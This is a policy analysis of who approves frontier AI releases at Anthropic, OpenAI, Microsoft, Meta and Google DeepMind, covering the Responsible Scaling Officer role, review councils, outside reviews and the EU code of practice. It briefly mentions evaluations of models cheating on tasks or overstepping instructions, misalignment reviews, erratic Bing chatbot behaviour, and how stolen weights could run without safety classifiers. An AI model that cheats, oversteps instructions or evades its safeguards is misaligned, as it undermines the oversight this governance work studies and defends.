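Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in early November. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions to develop or release a model, based on the company's assessment of the risks. The RSO also reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, handles reports of breaches, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The RSO and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

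One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them and decides whether a model meets them. The policy has no clause on who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, how long they serve or what other work they may do. The director of Naval Reactors also has wide authority, but serves an eight-year term that no single superior can cut short.

Anthropic has not specified what happens if Amodei and the RSO disagree about a risk report. Since the policy calls for both to approve, the RSO could presumably hold up a release by refusing, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot do. But if Amodei also chooses the RSO, he could end the disagreement by appointing someone else.

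The two executives had the final say under version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, and they kept it under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. The checks on them have changed more.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the board and the Trust learn of a decision | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval | Promptly after approval |
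| Who criticises the draft report | Internal teams that know the work | "Separate internal reviewers" | Staff whom the policy does not specify |
| Who receives reports of breaches | The RSO | The RSO or an executive who does not report to the RSO | The same |
| Which staff see the full report | A subset, with minimal redactions | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Who chooses outside reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the Trust | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |

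Reporting a breach has become easier. Under version 2.2, staff took complaints to the executive who ran the policy, although a complaint about the RSO's own conduct could go to the board. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. One remaining weakness is that the director who receives a complaint about the RSO need not come from outside the company. Palazzolo (2026) reports that two executives, Amodei and company president Daniela Amodei, sit on the board.

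The change in timing is a step backwards, because directors who hear about a decision before a launch can still object to it. Access to the full report has also narrowed. Palazzolo put Anthropic's workforce at around 3,000 in May, so the required 200 readers would be about one employee in fifteen. Anthropic said it made this change because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions.

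### The post's holders and their other jobs

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its first known Responsible Scaling Officer and also its chief technology officer. In October 2024 the post passed to another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (Silicon Republic, *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*). Four months later Fortune (2025) wrote that Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy, reported to Kaplan. Karnofsky was therefore helping to develop the safety rules while working for the research executive who applied them.

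McCandlish became chief architect in October 2025. Anthropic said he would continue to lead pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and take on more of the company's large-scale training. He reported to Daniela Amodei, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires new CTO with focus on AI infrastructure*. By November 2026 he was apparently RSO again. Brinsa (2026) gave him that title in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it is unclear when he took over from Kaplan.

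If McCandlish still leads pretraining, Anthropic's arrangement resembles the first of the four charts for the imaginary company, in which one executive both builds the model and signs off on its safety. US supervisors would not let the risk chief of a very large bank hold a comparable business job. Unlike in that chart, McCandlish does not run sales, and Amodei must also sign. But Amodei is also responsible for launches, so neither signature comes from someone whose only job is to judge the risk.

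A practical advantage of the overlap is that whoever runs pretraining can see a model becoming more capable months before an evaluator receives a finished version, and can slow the training without asking another department. Version 2.2 let the RSO limit further training of a model just below a danger threshold. OpenAI's Mark Chen wanted the same advantage when he moved safety staff into research.

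Anthropic's arrangement also resembles Chaigneau and colleagues' model, in which a board does best by hiring a manager who cares more about a neglected goal than the directors do. Anthropic's founders may well be such people. In the model, however, the board chooses the manager, and Anthropic's policy does not give its board the job of choosing the RSO. Anthropic is also stricter about outside reviewers than about the RSO. An outside reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, so a co-founder would not qualify.

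### The board and the Trust

The main check on the two executives is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that appoints some of its directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic praised for his experience in a heavily regulated industry. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes the company's announcement that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which it says allows the directors to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but this form does not require them to put safety first.

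Later that month Anthropic gave the Trust two powers. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, which Anthropic must then carry out, in public or in private. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas version 3.0 had required only consultation. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, so the trustees should know enough to decide when to use these powers.

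Without such a request, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions were right. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition applies. Anthropic itself decides whether the first applies, and Amodei and the RSO have the final say on the company's risk assessments.

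When a review does take place, the rules are fairly strong. The reviewers see everything the law allows Anthropic to share, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They cannot stop a release, though. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, which normally happens after the two executives have approved it. The company hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the directors and trustees look at the report.

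Anthropic also promises to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is closer to the third line's work.

### Four lapses in the first year

In October 2024, when it replaced the first version of the policy, Anthropic admitted four ways in which it had not fully followed that version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had not amended the policy before replacing some tests of how well a model could act on its own, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned.

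Anthropic judged that none of the lapses created more than minimal risk. The weak testing techniques seem the most serious, because they could miss a dangerous ability that an attacker would find with better ones. A three-day delay matters very little, and a company that discloses one is probably not hiding much longer delays of the same kind.

The company's remedies are more troubling than the lapses. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with informal forecasts. There were good arguments for both changes. Staff had found that the short interval led to hurried testing, and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But an RSO who has failed to meet a strict rule can propose a looser one, and the board then has to decide whether the old rule was bad or merely inconvenient. Directors who are not specialists will find that hard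 without advice from someone other than the RSO.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The best evidence in favour of the overlap comes from May 2025, when Kaplan was RSO. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3, the third level, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. If evaluators could not show that a model was safely below that threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

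Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards before establishing that it needed them. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. The rule placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, as the Columbia investigators thought it should. An executive keen to launch cheaply could have argued that the evidence of danger was too weak, but Kaplan and Amodei evidently did not take that view.

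But this was an easier decision than delaying a launch. Anthropic had been designing the safeguards since at least October 2024, and they allowed the company to release the model instead of shelving it. The case therefore shows that a research executive will accept extra protection under a clear rule, but it is weaker evidence of what the same executive would do if the protection were not ready.

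Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet shortly before the launch. On 14 May it excluded theft by "sophisticated" insiders from the standard, which covers employees with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights and those who can request temporary access. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the classifiers. Previously the standard excluded only insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. The company reasoned that would-be weapon makers were much more likely to trick the public version of the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. This argument is plausible, but it is less convincing because it came from someone who needed the standard met that month.

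The classifiers had a weakness that nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the estimate remained no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Signing off a safeguard at launch did not ensure that it kept working. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for revealing problems it had no obligation to disclose. He found the report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

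### Dropping the promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 still required the company to restrict releases and further training in that situation. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. It kept a list of safeguards it thought the whole industry should adopt, but said it could not promise to adopt them on its own.

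Anthropic described this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promised to delay if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures that Anthropic had yet to match. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause at other times.

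The argument has some force, since a pause by one company may only shift customers and researchers to its rivals. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A footnote in version 2.2 already covered that situation by letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. It could have kept the promise until it needed the exception. A promise to stop is also most useful under competitive pressure, because a company with no rivals has little reason to break it.

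The RSO's role in building the models matters more since the rewrite, because the policy now fixes less of the decision in advance. Under the old rule, an executive who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break a published commitment, and any employee could have reported the breach. Now an executive can comply fully by deciding that the benefits of continuing justify the risk and explaining this in a report. The Trust must approve the report if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing, but otherwise Amodei and the RSO decide.

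The board approved this change before directors appointed by the Trust formed a majority, and before the Trust had its power to request reviews.

### How fast was AI speeding up research?

Risk reports were supposed to make up for some of the lost commitment by letting outsiders follow Anthropic's reasoning. METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, reviewed the first one, from February. It concluded in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its claims about AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions.

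The second report followed on 14 August. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

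METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's private report was fairly candid, so there is little sign that the RSO's other job kept bad news from the people in charge. The company was less candid when it wrote for the public. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and someone could have rounded it the convenient way in good faith. But it mattered because the policy's threshold is a doubling, and crossing it brings closer outside scrutiny.

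METR also studied the question independently. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and reasonable changes to its analysis of benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

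METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic told the evaluators it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

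That secrecy may have a real safety reason, since faster rivals would add to the danger. But McCandlish's two jobs gave him conflicting interests in the redactions. As RSO, he should have wanted outsiders to be able to test the company's claims, but as chief architect he had training methods to protect. An RSO with no other job would also have had to weigh openness against helping competitors, but would not have been weighing their own department's secrets.

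Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR investigate at all. METR had more access than it expected, took no payment, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. The terms had also improved since an earlier, smaller review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company neither did so nor redacted anything. The policy's own rules for a full outside review would not allow such a veto. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing METR's investigation but supported a call for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

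### Crossing the threshold

The policy's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase, in a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If models normally became nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better, because two ninefold gains would fit into one year.

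Anthropic had revised this definition on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Under the revision, the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. That aim is reasonable, but the RSO and the chief executive propose such changes, and this one narrowed a test that their own models were close to meeting.

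At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

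METR's report may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Lawyers and investors also scrutinise securities filings, and a company that misleads them can be sued, so Anthropic had reasons to be careful that it did not have with a voluntary risk report.

The wording leaves open whether a full outside review is now required. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that its expectations crossed the threshold, but it has not named a model that did. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If Amodei and the RSO conclude that none of the models in it is "highly capable", a full review will happen only if the Trust asks for one or the company volunteers.

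## Microsoft, Meta and Google: committees, self-assessment and central review

At OpenAI and Anthropic, research executives take part in the safety sign-off. Microsoft, Meta and Google have each tried assigning it elsewhere. Microsoft shared a review board with OpenAI, which supplies many of its AI models. Meta has product teams describe the risks of their own products on a form, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sends models to internal councils. All three arrangements work only if somebody recognises that a release needs review, and the people deciding that are often in a hurry to launch.

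### Microsoft's board with OpenAI

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI shared the work of reviewing the safety of OpenAI models used in Microsoft products. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or before its use in a product. The board's job included finding out what the model could do. The companies set up the process in 2021, and by 2023 they had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

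OpenAI's members of the board did not work for the Microsoft executives who were waiting for the product, so they were more independent of the people shipping it than a head of safety inside Microsoft could have been, whoever her boss was.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new chatbot on Bing users in India. Drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

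When The New York Times asked about the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself, saying it had found that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it approved it later. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but it suggests that nobody had checked the board's records before replying, or that the records did not settle the matter.

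Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the chatbot's problems were already visible during the test, in November 2022. Microsoft released a preview to a wider public the following February, and the chatbot behaved so erratically in long conversations that the company limited them to five turns. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI had its own interest in the matter, since ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022, competed for the same users.

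Microsoft ran Bing and could switch the model on without the reviewers' approval, so their independence did not help. An airline can't legally carry passengers in an aircraft that the FAA has not certified, but the joint board's authority came only from an agreement between two companies. The engineers may also have thought of the trial as an experiment rather than a release, although this made no difference to the people in India who used it.

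The test also raised a question about appeal routes. An OpenAI employee who learned of it could in principle have gone to OpenAI's directors. Windows Central has since reported an allegation that Sam Altman did not tell the directors about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegation.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft also trains AI models itself. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal standard for AI and advises on sensitive uses. In 2024 the office was outside the engineering divisions, in the legal and corporate affairs group under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Formally, this is the side-by-side arrangement.

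But the office does not necessarily make the final decision. In February 2025 Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework, one of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under that version, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme. Those officers or their delegates then decide whether to approve the model, and must consider whether its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

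Microsoft described these officers by their responsibility and did not name them. Outsiders reading the framework therefore can't tell whether a particular delegate also has a product to deliver, and the same is true of OpenAI's framework.

### Meta's questionnaire

Meta changes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp constantly, and each change may expose private data or put children at risk. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all the checking. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. An AI system would approve most algorithm updates, new safety features and changes to how people share content.

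Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its work. It then receives what Meta calls an "instant decision", which lists the risks the AI system identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch. TipRanks, summarising NPR's report, says the plan also covered sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. Products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Meta also said that large language models were starting to do better than people "for select policy areas".

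TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* includes a more sympathetic outside view from a woman who had spoken to NPR. She argued that human reviewers can get through only so much work, so a company that wants both speed and quality will have to rely more on AI, but that the systems need human checks too. Meta said that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. Since 2012, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also obliged Meta to review product updates for privacy, so a regulator can ask whether an automated decision still amounts to a review.

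Meta's questionnaire gives product teams, its first line, part of the second line's job. Specialists can still write the questions and set the rules, but the AI system assesses a product largely from its makers' description of it. That description can be misleading even when the team is honest. A team that thinks of a new feature as a small change to an old one will describe it that way, much as Boeing's staff presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. A team with a launch date also has a reason to keep its answers simple, because a complicated answer may send the feature to a slower human review.

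Automation could still catch more problems than the old system did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta's teams propose 1,000 changes a month, of which 30 are seriously risky. Reviewers who have to check all 1,000 are rushed and catch 60% of the risky ones, or 18. Now suppose the form sends them only 100 changes and the AI system approves the rest. The reviewers examine those 100 more carefully and catch 90% of the risky ones among them.

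| Risky changes the form sends to people, of 30 | Risky changes people catch | Compared with 18 before |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 24.3 | Better |
| 20 | 18 | The same |
| 15 | 13.5 | Worse |

The new process is better only if the form picks out more than two-thirds of the risky changes. To find out, Meta would need to have people recheck some of the changes the AI system approved. A small sample would not be enough. If the form missed 10 risky changes among 900 approvals, a random check of 90 would find one on average, and would quite often find none. Internal audit is suited to this work because it has no launch date to meet.

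The reported plan concerned changes to products. Meta published a separate Frontier AI Framework for its most capable models in February 2025. Under it, research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with other specialists joining when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires stronger safeguards. This process is closer to OpenAI's than to the questionnaire because senior people make the decision, although the teams that built the model help write the assessment.

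In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered its AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. In October Meta told staff in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there as automated checks replaced manual ones. If the form misses too much and Meta has to return to manual checks, it will have fewer experienced reviewers to do them.

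### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two review councils of its own. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council checks research and projects against Google's published AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems.

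King's title suggests that reviewing is King's main job, but Ibrahim and Legg also have other jobs. The Basel Committee's objection to "dual hatting" would apply to a chief operating officer like Ibrahim at a bank. Sharing the chair with King reduces the problem, and a chief operating officer doesn't necessarily run model development. Legg's position is more like Jared Kaplan's at Anthropic, since both are founders and senior scientists with formal roles in safety.

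Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which took effect in February 2025, was partly the source of the councils' powers. It defined critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Early tests had lower alert thresholds, and if a model crossed one, staff drew up a response plan for approval by bodies "such as" the two DeepMind councils "and/or" a third, the Google Trust & Compliance Council. This wording let Google choose which of them would review a given model.

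The Responsibility and Safety Council did more than approve plans. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it gave guidance during the model's development, looked at the final safety results and "made release decisions". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has never had that much authority.

Google also had evaluators outside the team that built the model run the final safety tests, called assurance evaluations. The evaluators told the developers only their general findings and kept the test questions secret, because a team that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. This protects the results from the developers' influence even if the evaluators and developers share a boss further up.

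### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing document

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

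Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card once it had used people's feedback to improve the model for its full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

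The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an expert on AI governance who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document on specific tests. Google had found that the model was significantly better at hacking and in some other areas, though not yet to a dangerous level. A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in the summer, with sections on dangerous capabilities and outside testers' findings.

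That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

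If the Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision, it presumably could have held the model back until the card was ready. Google said that the tests were complete, so a short summary need not have taken three weeks. An outsider can't tell whether the council did not ask for one or somebody let the launch go ahead without it.

Version 2.0 of the framework gave the council no rule it could use to insist on publication before a launch. Google said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious danger that safeguards had not removed, but it did not promise to tell the public anything before a launch. A safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, needed approval only before "general availability", and only for a model that had reached a critical level. A product team could therefore release an "experimental"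 model to the public without that approval. The council would have had to decide for itself to insist on publication, against a team that wanted to release the model as soon as possible.

A publication rule has an advantage over most safety conditions because anyone can check whether the company has met it. An outsider can't judge whether the council was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking skills, but can see on launch day that there is no report. There is still a reasonable argument against making publication a condition, since a document does not make a model safer and a hard deadline might produce more thin cards like the first one. Google's early users may also have found faults that its testers had missed.

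### The names disappear

Google has since extended its approval requirement to more launches and stopped naming the approvers in its framework. The second column gives each version's main rule, which applies only to models at the capability levels shown.

| Version | Launches that need approval | Capability level | Who approves the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | General availability | Critical | "Appropriate corporate governance body"; councils named for response plans |
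| 3.0, September 2025 | Any external release, and large internal uses for models that speed up AI research | Critical | "Appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Any external release, and high-risk internal uses for research and misalignment risks | Critical, or a lower "tracked" level | "Appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) closed much of the gap opened by the word "experimental", because a public preview is clearly an external release. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also requires the company to test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the first external release. The company may skip that test for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

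That function has considerable discretion. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, since Google's release would then add little danger. Google's framework, unlike OpenAI's, does not commit the company to saying publicly when it relies on this argument.

Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly allocated responsibility for managing risk, but does not identify anyone who holds that responsibility. A researcher at GovAI objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers still cannot learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher thought the update was an improvement overall, mainly because it catches some risks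 earlier and calls for stronger security.

Stelling and colleagues had already given Google's framework 12% for safety culture, and 10% on the component that measures whether senior leaders visibly commit to managing risk. The scores are for a document, so they may underrate what Google's staff do.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases". A separate AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to advise on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Its role is advisory, so it lets directors follow safety work but does not give them a vote on each launch.

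The Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions in April 2025, but the forum was making them by February 2026. Google may have moved the power to a different group or only renamed the council. A forum of product managers would return sign-off to the people delivering the model, while a forum of King's staff would keep it separate from them. Google does not mention the forum in the framework, so the framework does not show which happened.

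### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google's publishing habits improved after the dispute. It released a report alongside Gemini 3, explaining how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access. A large company can evidently publish its safety document on time, but Google has not said whether a review body required it to. Public criticism and new legal duties to publish could also have prompted the change.

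With Gemini 4, Google was more cautious about the release itself. On 30 September 2026 it offered its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group for the time being, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, describes the safety work.

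Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers outside testing, attempts to get past the safeguards, and whether the model cheats on tasks or oversteps its instructions. It found that AI was not yet significantly speeding up Google's AI research as a whole, though it had automated some parts. The report is far fuller than the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the release was restricted, most people could not use the model before Google had explained the risks.

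Google soon followed with a second model, which it announced on 28 October as its strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It gave developers, businesses, scientists and consumers access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A reviewer with the authority to stop the release could still have held the model back during the 13 days between the announcement and wide access.

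Different people put their names to the safety account of Argon and the launch of Carbon. At OpenAI, by contrast, Mia Glaese helped present Astra's danger rating while sharing responsibility for building the model. But someone who writes a blog post has not necessarily approved anything. Congress could question Michael Teal about MCAS because Boeing's records showed that he had approved the change. Investigators could not tell from Google's framework alone whom to question about Gemini 4, and would first have to ask the company.

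## What laws, codes and outside assessors require of the reporting line

A company that does not tell the public who approves its models may still have to tell a regulator. Rules on advanced AI in Europe and three American states apply, or will soon apply, to the largest developers. They mostly require a company to document how it manages severe risks and to follow what it documented. Only the European rules address which executive may hold which job, and even they let a company argue for a different arrangement.

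### Four roles in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 that sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other means, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta declined. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

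The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for these risks into four roles.

| Role | The job | Who might hold it | Limit on the holder's other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body | None stated |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development | None stated |
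| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and conduct risk assessments | At least one member of executive management, such as a chief risk officer | No responsibility for research, products or other core business that may create the risk |
| Assurance | Tell the board, or a similar body, whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or a board sub-committee, for example | None stated |

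This is close to the three lines model with the board on top. Only the limit on the monitoring role forbids combining roles. The owners are the executives who run research or products, so under that limit nobody can be both an owner and a monitor. The code has no matching clause for assurance, so its wording alone would not stop a chief risk officer from vouching for her own work. This omission is odd because the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) protects the independence of its third line more strictly than that of its second.

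The ban is also not absolute. A company's basic duty is to allocate the four roles in a way that suits its structure, and the code presumes it has done so if it follows the arrangement in the table. A company with a merged line would lose that presumption and would have to persuade the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, that its own arrangement works. Smaller companies need someone to support and monitor risk management, but the code does not repeat the ban for them.

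The clause limits the monitoring executive's responsibilities but does not restrict whom she reports to, so a chief risk officer who reported to the head of research could satisfy the wording. She would have to belong to the company's executive management, though, so a head of safety two levels below the chief executive probably would not qualify.

OpenAI's organization chart does not fit this scheme well. Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she could not hold the monitoring role. Saachi Jain could be a better candidate, but she works for Glaese and may not count as executive management. OpenAI's published framework assigns oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary but does not say who holds the other three roles. That document is a summary, and the full version may name a separate executive, though that person could sit in the Irish subsidiary, far from the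 people who decide on a launch.

Two other parts of the code could matter as much as the ban. Boards must make sure that the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power, which the Superalignment team reportedly lacked. Companies must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, so an official could find out who accepted the risk of a particular model even if the public cannot. But the AI Office normally receives the full report on a model only when the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so it would usually be asking after the launch.

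### Three state laws about frameworks

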